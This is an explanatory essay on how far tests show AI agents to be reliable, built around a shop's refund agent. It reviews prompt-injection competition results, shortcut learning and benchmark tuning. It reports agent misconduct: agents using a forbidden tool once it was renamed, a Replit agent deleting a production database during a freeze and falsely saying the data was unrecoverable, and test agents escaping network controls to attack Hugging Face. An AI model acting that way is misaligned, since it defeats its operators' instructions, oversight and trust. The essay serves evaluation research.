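These rates measure how often attacks succeed after a long search, so the shop shouldn't read them as the chance that one hostile message will work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, the detector's own confidence scores. They tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. This approach is standard in computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows the design. But a shop also needs to know how hard a defence is to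 break, because a detector that stops only careless attackers still has some use, as Nasr and colleagues accept.

### Public competitions

The security firm Gray Swan has run large competitions in which anyone can attack agents for prize money. The first ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour that the organisers targeted.

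That is about 3.4% of attempts. The paper reports a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions rather than by individual attempts. Either figure is defensible, but comparing one with a rate from another study requires checking what each study divided by.

Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded far more often (27.1%) than attacks typed directly to the agent (5.7%). This suggests that the refund agent should be more suspicious of a document attached to a message than of the message itself.

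The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models.

#### The 2026 results

In Gray Swan's next competition, an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done. An attacker of the refund desk would have to get the agent to send the forbidden refund and then report, say, that it had closed the case normally. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of the companies whose models were tested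 also sponsored the competition and supplied co-authors.

Despite Opus 4.5's low attack success rate, attackers found at least one successful attack for 13 of its 37 target behaviours (35%). For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, so they are not an upper bound for a skilled attacker, who could do better than average.

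After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the selected attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model could therefore get a perfect score on a fixed suite of attacks built against weak models without being tested much. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a related reason for holding competitions, which is that the leading models increasingly resist the attacks that testers already know.

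### A 1% chance, repeated

Most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 22% over 25 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵) and 63% over 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A tester who tried each attack once would report 99% resistance, but the shop could still expect a determined customer to succeed within a day or two.

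Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It is too pessimistic when cases differ in difficulty, as ShellBench's tasks did. If the 1% came from one request type in a hundred that any attacker could always exploit, while the other 99 were safe, then repeating an attack 100 times on a randomly chosen type would still succeed only 1% of the time. The shop can also intervene, for example by suspending an account after its tenth strange message.

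The formula is too optimistic when the attacker can learn. An attacker who reads the agent's replies can make his thirtieth attempt much better than his first. He can also choose the exploitable request type instead of picking one at random.

A single success may also lead to many more. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models they had originally beaten. The attacks often failed the second time, but they still worked at least half the time, even on the Claude and GPT models. In the refund desk example, an attacker whose message works half the time could keep sending it to get more refunds.

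CAISI tested the effect of repetition by trying each attack 25 times, with five attacker goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically every attack would have succeeded at least once, so some cases must have been much harder than others. CAISI notes that the average also mixes goals of very different seriousness. For a shop, an agent that hands over the whole customer file, even rarely, is a bigger worry than one that often sends a pointless email.

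### What developers publish

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes how the company tested the model and compares several models on a prompt-injection benchmark. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news digest, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has 28 scenarios and a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work in many situations. It replaced the benchmark from the 2025 competition, on which Claude models had become so hard to attack that their scores barely differed.

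Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases when they had 15 attempts, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). With 15 attempts, the rates for other models were 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences are large, but Anthropic helped design the test and published the results, and the test used a fixed list of attacks that weren't adapted to each model.

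In a separate test of agents that operate a web browser, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The headline overstates the result, because 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a low failure rate.

An agent's vulnerability can depend heavily on where it operates. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The share of attacks that had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result therefore doesn't show that an agent using the same model to operate a screen is safe.

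Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. Because the attacker and its number of attempts stayed the same, the drop to 1.4% is decent evidence that the new safeguards help. But these rates are shares of all attacks, and the chance that the attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts could be a good deal higher.

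The next table compares some of the published rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures are from another Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38.2% |
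| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

Every measured attack success rate is below the rate calculated by assuming that attempts are independent, which fits the idea that attacks fail in some cases whatever the attacker sends. The gap is small after 10 or 15 attempts but large after 100. A tester who measured only the first attempt and applied the formula would have predicted that Opus 4.5 almost always fails within 100 attempts, but it resisted all 100 in 37% of cases.

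Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of injection test, which used known attacks. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Customers can't compare OpenAI's score with a rate after 200 attempts, so for both companies' models they have to rely on outside tests or run their own.

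### Whether the tests measure the agent or the testers

Claude Opus 4.5 appears in enough of these studies to show what a sceptic has in mind.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2026 competition, all attempts by all participants | 0.5% |
| Selected attacks that had beaten at least one model in that competition | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's adaptive browser attacks, no added safeguards | 8.0% |
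| 2026 competition, behaviours with at least one success | 35% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |

Differences between the tasks explain some of the spread. Even so, it would be accurate to say either that attacks on this model succeed one time in two hundred or that they succeed more than half the time. A sceptic would say that these numbers mostly reflect how hard people tried. In CAISI's experiment, a few people's work raised the attack success rate against the same model from 11% to 81%. A low rate could mean that the agent is strong or that the attackers were lazy, unskilled or short of time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and can at most show that the evaluators tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

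Attack tests are useful because no other kind of test searches for the worst input. A shop's agent might handle ordinary refunds for a year without facing a serious attack, and the shop wouldn't learn whether the agent could withstand one. A successful attack is firm evidence of a vulnerability, which someone can then examine and perhaps fix. Models' rankings also seem more stable than the rates at which attacks succeed. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude models in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions. In 2026 most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160 each), and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. They think the ranking reflects the models, but they warn readers not to treat the rates as measures of security in real use.

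An attack test's result depends on how much effort the attacker makes, so testers can fix that effort and report it. A result such as "8.0%, adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment, no added safeguards" lets the reader see how much effort went in. Two agents can be compared fairly if they face the same attacker with the same budget. The report should also give the attacker's computing budget, what the attacker knew about the defence, and whether the attacker saw the agent's replies.

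This answers most of the objection, but not the part about skill, because an expert's message and a beginner's message each count as one attempt. The 2026 competition turned up five families of attacks that worked, with slight changes, in several scenarios and on several models. Four of those families came from one person each. If those four people had not taken part, the same number of attempts would have produced a more reassuring result.

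A shop can't judge the effort behind the attacks it will face by the size of its refunds, because attackers can reuse methods developed for other targets. The largest family of attacks in the 2026 competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Nobody will spend weeks of expert work to steal $60, but someone who finds an attack like that while targeting a bank can try it on the shop's refund desk with almost no extra effort.

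## Why brittleness appears outside the tested conditions

Agents also fail on new inputs that no attacker designed. When the shop starts selling furniture, opens a French website or replaces its order system, its agent receives requests unlike those in the test suite.

Suppose the agent handles 98% of familiar requests correctly but only 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of requests are unfamiliar, its overall success rate is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. If the unfamiliar share rises to 30%, the success rate falls to 80.6%, and failures per 1,000 requests rise from 49 to 194. In both cases, the agent would still score 98% on a test suite containing only familiar requests.

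Such a suite can also lead the shop to choose the wrong agent. Suppose a second agent succeeds on 94% of familiar requests and 80% of unfamiliar ones.

| Unfamiliar share of requests | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| 30% | 80.6% | 89.8% |

The second agent is the better choice once more than about 9% of requests are unfamiliar.

Adding a few unfamiliar cases to the suite doesn't help much. If 5 tasks in a suite of 100 are unfamiliar, an agent with a true 40% success rate on such tasks will still pass at least three of the five about 32% of the time. It's better to test unfamiliar cases separately and in larger numbers, then weight the success rates on familiar and unfamiliar cases by how often the shop expects each.

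Four mechanisms help explain why an agent's success rate can be so much lower on unfamiliar cases.

### Agents that tie on the test suite

Suppose a developer writes ten prompts for the refund agent, and each version passes 98% of the suite. No test includes an order that arrived in two parcels a week apart. Some versions count the 30 days from the first parcel and others from the second, so the shop's rule for such orders depends on which version the developer happens to pick.

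*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies models that learn to predict a label from an input, such as a diagnosis from a scan. Developers usually check such a model on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. The paper calls the training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on this check. If those models behave differently on other data, the check can't identify the one the developer wants.

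To show that this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets a model's starting values. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their results varied on stress tests, which probe behaviour that matters in real use. The researchers found this pattern in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

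The variation between copies is important evidence of underspecification, because a mismatch between training and real use would tend to affect all copies in the same way. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. A model trained on photographs of those lesions can improve its predictions by relying on the ink, so training pushes every copy towards using it. With underspecification, training may produce a good model, but the developer cannot identify it from the test score.

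A shop that buys access to a finished model chooses the prompt, harness settings and model version, though not the random seed used in training. Several combinations of these choices may score equally on its test suite. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments don't show how much the resulting agents would differ, but the shop can find out by running several of them on new kinds of cases. If they handle the two-parcel order differently, the suite needs a test for it.

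### Cues that stop working

A model may also pass a test by relying on a cue that happens to appear alongside the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

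A random split between training and test pictures can't reveal this shortcut, because shape and position are linked in both sets. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

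The refund agent could learn a similar shortcut if developers tuned it on requests in which every customer past the 30-day limit wrote angrily and everyone else wrote politely. An agent that refused angry customers would then pass the test, however the shop split those requests between tuning and testing. To tell this rule from the right one, the shop needs to test the agent with an angry customer on day 12 and a polite one on day 45.

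#### Renaming a forbidden tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents rely on the names of tools when deciding what is safe. The researchers gave each agent a safe tool and a harmful one, and explained that either would complete the task. They prohibited the harmful tool by name and described the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, while successive messages put growing pressure on the agent to finish. The researchers used 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines and financial losses.

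Models were tested in scenarios with a forbidden tool whose name suggested harm, then with the same tool under an innocuous name. In one scenario, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tool's function and the rest of the warning stayed the same. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios under the harmful name and 59.3% under the innocuous one. The average for 12 models rose from 46.9% to 64.2%.

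The four models that used the forbidden tool least under its harmful name had the four largest increases, partly because they had more room to rise. Gemini 2.0 Flash, already at 77.8%, increased by only 0.9 points. Even so, a company that tested only with alarming names would have overestimated how safe the best models were.

Sehwag and colleagues attribute the increases to "shallow alignment", meaning that the models react to harmful-sounding words without reasoning about consequences. The models probably didn't lack knowledge of the rules, because they almost always answered no when asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. But a tool's alarming name also serves as a warning each time the agent reads its list of tools, so some of the increase may come from losing that warning.

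The models are now old, and the 59.3% was measured with agents under mounting pressure whose only permitted tool never worked, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents misuse tools in ordinary work. Still, the result suggests that the shop should repeat its safety tests with different tool names, especially if a supplier might rename a tool in an update.

### One slip leads to unfamiliar situations

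Each action an agent takes affects what it sees next. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, its next steps depend on the wrong customer's records, and it may never have learned how to recover from that mistake.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert. If the refund agent learned from records of experienced employees who never opened the wrong order, those records would contain no example of how to recover from that mistake.

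Ross and Bagnell showed that the possible loss can grow with the square of the task's length:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is the learner's average chance per step of acting differently from the expert, measured only in situations the expert reaches.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a mistake. It can make a mistake at each of T steps, with an average probability of ε per step. A mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never reached, where ε doesn't measure its error rate, so it could incur a penalty of 1 on every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the bound is T × ε × T = T²ε.

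With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, the bound allows an extra cost of 4 for a 20-step task and 16 for a 40-step one. The agent would average about 2 bad steps in the shorter task and 7 in the longer one if every slip spoiled all the remaining steps, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 if each slip affected only its own step.

A later method, DAgger, addresses the problem by letting the learner act, having the expert show what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and retraining the learner on all the examples collected so far. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced DAgger, proves that the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T². According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), the main advantage is that the expert teaches the learner how to recover from its past mistakes.

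The T² bound is a poor forecast for current agents. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so it encounters the results of its own mistakes. An agent can also notice and correct an error. But it practises in simulated systems, and a mistake in the shop's own order system may create a situation that none of the simulations contained.

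The shop can test how well the agent recovers from mistakes by starting some runs after one has occurred. For example, the agent could begin with the wrong customer's order open, or with a record showing that it has already refunded the wrong item. If every run starts from a correct state, the tests cover these situations only when the agent makes the mistake itself.

### Tuning until the suite passes

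Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for an agent on 50 tests and keeps the one with the best score. Even if every prompt has a true success rate of 80%, and their results vary independently, the best one will pass about 90% of the tests on average. The extra ten points are luck, and the agent's success rate on new requests will still be 80%.

Developers also read the failed runs and fix the errors they find. If the agent miscounts the days for an order delivered on 29 February, they may add a line about 29 February to the prompt. That test then passes, but the agent may still miscount the days for other orders that cross the end of February. Many such fixes can produce an agent that has a specific fix for every test but few general rules. Rehan found this kind of gap between visible and hidden tests after changing the specifications.

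*MacArena*, a set of tests for agents that operate Apple computers, points out that benchmarks such as OSWorld, which has agents use ordinary desktop programs, are used both to evaluate agents and to train them by reinforcement learning. A model trained in OSWorld may have learned useful skills, but its score there is weaker evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

According to MacPaw, the company behind MacArena, the benchmark has 421 tasks: 221 from OSWorld, 151 from an earlier Mac benchmark and 49 new ones. Paper Notes' *MacArena*, a third-party summary, reports that models ranked differently on the transferred tasks and the native Mac ones. We'd expect this if some models had adapted to OSWorld in particular. But with only 49 new tasks, each one changes a score by about two points, so models with close scores could swap places by chance.

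### Ready-made recipes for Mac tasks

An agent may do well on familiar tasks because its harness includes instructions for them. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu et al., 2026) examined this with 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, such as adding a calendar event or exporting a presentation. It compared a plain agent, which used only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, with agents in two more elaborate harnesses. One of these harnesses, OpenClaw, comes with a library of skills, which are ready-made instructions for particular programs.

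Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of tasks as a plain agent and 73.7% in OpenClaw. To see how much the recipes contributed, the researchers separated tasks that had a suitable recipe from those that didn't, and left out unclear cases. The table shows success rates for six of the eight models that ran in both harnesses.

| Model | With a recipe: plain → OpenClaw | No recipe: plain → OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
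| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% → 89.4% | 16.2% → 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% → 80.6% | 13.8% → 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.6% → 77.9% | 45.6% → 33.8% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 28.2% → 64.6% | 19.4% → 22.5% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 28.7% → 52.9% | 15.6% → 13.1% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 21.3% → 43.6% | 9.4% → 8.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its recipes. The results for GPT-5.4 and the Qwen models support this, since their advantage nearly or completely disappeared on tasks without a recipe. But Claude and Gemini did about 30 points better in OpenClaw whether or not the task had a recipe, so they must have benefited from something else, perhaps OpenClaw's direct access to files and commands. The two models missing from the table failed every task in OpenClaw because they couldn't write tool calls in the format it required.

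The lack of recipes may also explain part of Claude's fall in OpenClaw from 89.4% to 45.6%, but the tasks without recipes were probably harder anyway. The plain agent, which never had recipes, fell from 55.9% to 16.2%. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests the effect of recipes better by running the same 87 tasks with and without them, so task difficulty can't explain the difference in scores.

The mix of tasks still affects the overall score. The published percentages fit a split of 376 tasks with a recipe and 160 without, and Claude succeeded 76% of the time on these 536 tasks in OpenClaw. If 160 tasks had a recipe and 376 did not, and Claude's success rate in each group stayed the same, its overall rate would be 59%. The benchmark also includes niche tools such as GifGrep and SongSee, for which OpenClaw provides recipes, so a user with other software might see a lower rate.

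#### Four versions of one task

Claude in OpenClaw succeeded in at least one of four attempts on 85.2% of tasks, but in all four on only 58.6%. Fu and colleagues present this gap as a lack of consistency, but the four attempts were probably four versions of the same task rather than repeated runs. The benchmark has four versions of each of 169 original tasks, with different wording and details such as names and dates, and the two percentages correspond to 144 and 99 of those 169 tasks.

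If so, Claude succeeded on every version of 99 tasks, failed every version of 25, and had mixed results on the other 45. Some of the mixed results would be due to chance and some to the changes in wording and details. A developer who had tuned the agent on one version of each task would have had little warning of failures on the other versions.

### New code, harder problems and leaked answers

Coding benchmarks show how hard it is to isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 code repositories, according to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). SWE-bench-Live has 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and its creators keep adding recent problems.

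*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer benchmark, reports that agents solved far fewer of its problems than of those in the older, fixed sets. They did especially badly in large codebases and on problems that required changes to several files. The paper treats live benchmarks as important for measuring true generalisation.

Unfamiliar code is one possible reason for the lower scores, but there are others. Problems that involve several files are hard even for someone who knows the code. Leaked answers had raised scores on the older benchmark, so scores on the newer one could look low by comparison even if it is no harder. SWE-bench-Live also selects its tasks automatically, so it may contain more faulty tests, a problem that affected even the hand-checked SWE-bench Verified.

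A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing smaller groups of problems.

| Comparison | What to keep the same | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems published before and after the model's training data ends | Repository and size of the fix | Leaked answers |
| Problems from old and new repositories | Publication date and size of the fix | Unfamiliar code |
| Fixes to one file and to several files | Repository and publication date | Difficulty |

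These comparisons are only approximate, because two fixes of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Still, they would be much more informative than comparing the average scores of two benchmarks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes SWE-bench Pro's tasks as longer and more complex, so unfamiliarity may not be the cause of a lower score there.

### Holding out whole tools, domains and months

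To test how an agent handles unfamiliar cases, a developer has to keep some cases out of tuning. Choosing them at random usually leaves near-copies of them in the tuning set. For example, each of MacAgentBench's 676 tasks has three other versions. If a developer held out a random quarter of the tasks, the chance that all three other versions of a held-out task were also held out would be about 1.6% (0.25³). The developer would therefore have tuned the agent on at least one near-copy of about 98% of the test tasks.

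The shop should instead hold out whole groups of requests from tuning and test the agent on them. It could hold out every gift-card order, every furniture order, or every request that uses the courier's tracking tool. It could also tune the agent on requests from January to June and test it on July's. These tests measure different things. July's requests show how the agent copes with gradual change, but may not include a new tool.

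Test conditions can also be grouped by language. In *macOSWorld*, Yang et al. (2025) tested six agents in several languages and found that they performed 28.8% worse on average in Arabic than in English. A shop that tests its agent in English shouldn't assume that the agent will score as well on a site in another language.

The shop has to form these groups before tuning begins and keep developers from reading them. It also needs several groups of each kind, because 200 requests that use one held-out tool measure performance with that tool precisely but give little evidence about performance with the next tool the shop buys. Five held-out tools with 40 requests each would give better evidence about that.

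A low score on a held-out group could mean that the group is simply harder. The shop can check this by preparing two agents from the same model, tuning one on electronics orders and the other on furniture orders, and testing both on both. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Agent | Electronics orders | Furniture orders |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on electronics | 95% | 70% |
| Tuned on furniture | 80% | 90% |

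The agent tuned on electronics orders scores 95% on those orders but 70% on furniture orders, a drop of 25 points. An agent tuned on furniture orders scores 90% on them, so 20 of those points reflect the lack of furniture tuning and 5 reflect the difference between the two kinds of order.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that fit into this design. A stratified test reports results separately for each group, such as gift-card and credit-card orders. A shifted test changes the conditions for a whole set of cases, for example by moving them to the new order system. A contrastive test changes one detail of a single case and checks whether the outcome changes as it should, much like the metamorphic tests of reworded requests.

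Once developers have fixed the failures they found on a held-out group, that group has become part of tuning, and a better score on it no longer shows how the agent handles unfamiliar cases. The shop will need new groups from time to time. Recent requests are the easiest source, and SWE-bench-Live renews its tasks in the same way.

### Whether anything is unfamiliar to a large model

D'Amour and colleagues assume that a training distribution exists and that testers can draw new cases from it. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text that outsiders usually can't inspect, so the shop can't prove that a tool or type of request is new to the model. For example, the model may have read the courier's public manual even if the shop never used that courier in tuning.

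A model may have read about a held-out tool during training, but this matters less when the agent fails than when it succeeds. If a shop's agent fails with the tool, the shop has found a weakness whether or not the model had read about it. If the agent succeeds, it may have generalised, or it may have recognised something from training. Recognition is less likely with tools the shop invented itself or problems published after the model's training data ends.

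The shop knows which cases it used for tuning and testing, so it can treat any others as unfamiliar for its own purposes. It can estimate how common these are by calculating, for instance, what share of last month's requests involved a product, policy or tool that isn't in its suite. The shop can use that share in the mixture calculation, although it is only an approximate measure of novelty.

### Whether more capable models solve the problem

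Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger datasets don't remove shortcuts. Much of their evidence came from image classifiers, and models have since become far more general. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, even when both used the same harness.

MacAgentBench offers some support too. Claude and Gemini gained as much from OpenClaw on tasks without recipes as on tasks with them, while the smaller Qwen models gained little or nothing. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that a newer agent reached a 69.2% success rate on the benchmark using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, compared with 58.4% for GPT-5.4, the best plain agent in the original study. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practice on similar Mac tasks.

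The evidence for safety is weaker. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between models' safety in PropensityBench and their scores on LMArena, a public ranking of general ability. They conclude that capability and safety are largely separate. But they compared only 12 models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive. AgentPerturb also found only a weak link between capability and resistance to noise.

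More capable models probably generalise better on average, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the refund agent's success rate on unfamiliar requests doubled from 40% to 80%, and 30% of requests were unfamiliar, it would handle 92.6% of all requests correctly, compared with 98% on the familiar test suite. The share of unfamiliar requests may also grow as models improve, because a shop whose agent handles refunds well is likely to give it warranty claims next.

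## Evidence from agents in real use

Once the shop's agent serves real customers, it meets cases that no tester thought of, such as a photo of a handwritten receipt or a parcel for which the courier has recorded two delivery dates. It also has to work with the shop's real order system, which contains half-finished entries and old notes that a simulated system usually leaves out.

A failure enters the records only if somebody notices it. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, while one who is wrongly given a refund probably won't. A count of complaints therefore makes the agent look too strict, even if it is more often too generous.

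Records from real use also make it difficult to compare an agent with employees, because a shop chooses which requests the agent gets. If it sends most of the simple requests to the agent and most of the hard ones to employees, the agent may have a higher success rate only because its requests were easier.

| | Simple requests | Hard requests | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 18 errors in 900 (2%) | 20 errors in 100 (20%) | 3.8% |
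| Employees | 1 error in 100 (1%) | 90 errors in 900 (10%) | 9.1% |

The agent makes errors twice as often as the employees on both kinds of request, but its overall error rate is less than half of theirs because it received a larger share of the easier kind. A controlled test would have given the agent and the employees the same requests.

### How companies limit their agents

Companies rarely publish their records, so for *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked the people who build agents about their work. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot.

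Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigated faults in live software but could only write reports for engineers. Several teams released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were available.

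Most teams also had people check the agent's work. In the survey, 74% used human checking, 52% used a judging model and 42% used fixed rules, and many combined methods. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 74% represents 23 people and could easily be off by 15 points. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use.

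Practitioners named reliability as their biggest development problem, yet these agents had reached users. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues explain this by the limits that teams put on the agents. Such limits are sensible, but they narrow what an agent's record can show. For example, if a person always takes over by the tenth step, the record can't show what the agent would have done at the thirtieth.

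The survey can't show whether the limits made these deployments succeed. The researchers found participants largely through their professional networks, and the 86 systems would not include agents that teams had abandoned as unreliable. Those agents may have had the same step limits. Companies may also allow more steps now, since the interviewed teams used earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3.

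### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with a coding agent from Replit, according to NDTV. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also disregarded an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

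The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it, according to Fortune (2025). LatestLY reproduces his post saying that "the rollback did work".

A test could have caught much of this. The tester would give the agent a copy of the database, declare a freeze, and present a problem that the agent might try to fix by changing the database. A final-state check would show whether the database had changed, and an assertion on the trajectory would show whether the agent had asked before acting. To test the false claim about recovery, the tester could delete some data, leave a working backup, and ask the agent whether the data can be restored.

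The agent could have passed such a test and still broken the freeze after days of work on one project, with a long history of errors and corrections. The incident also doesn't show how often Replit's agent did this kind of thing, since nobody published the number of projects in which it had access to live data. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" doesn't establish the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened.

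Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had reported recovering the data. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated. A researcher using this database to count permanent losses would include one that didn't happen.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones, improve its recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent only plans. Separating the databases protects production data even if the agent follows instructions no better than before, because the agent can't reach the production database.

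### When tests reached real systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had acted on real organisations' systems. The incidents show what agents did outside a simulation, but the conditions were unusual because the testers had asked the agents to solve hacking challenges and had reduced or removed safeguards that normally apply to customers.

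#### Hugging Face

During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July, agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

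OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, had used an unsanctioned message board, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 700 joined the attack.

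The agents read one another's messages, so one agent's idea could influence hundreds of others. For estimating a failure rate, this is closer to one observation than to 1,200. The 58% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that such an agent would join an attack.

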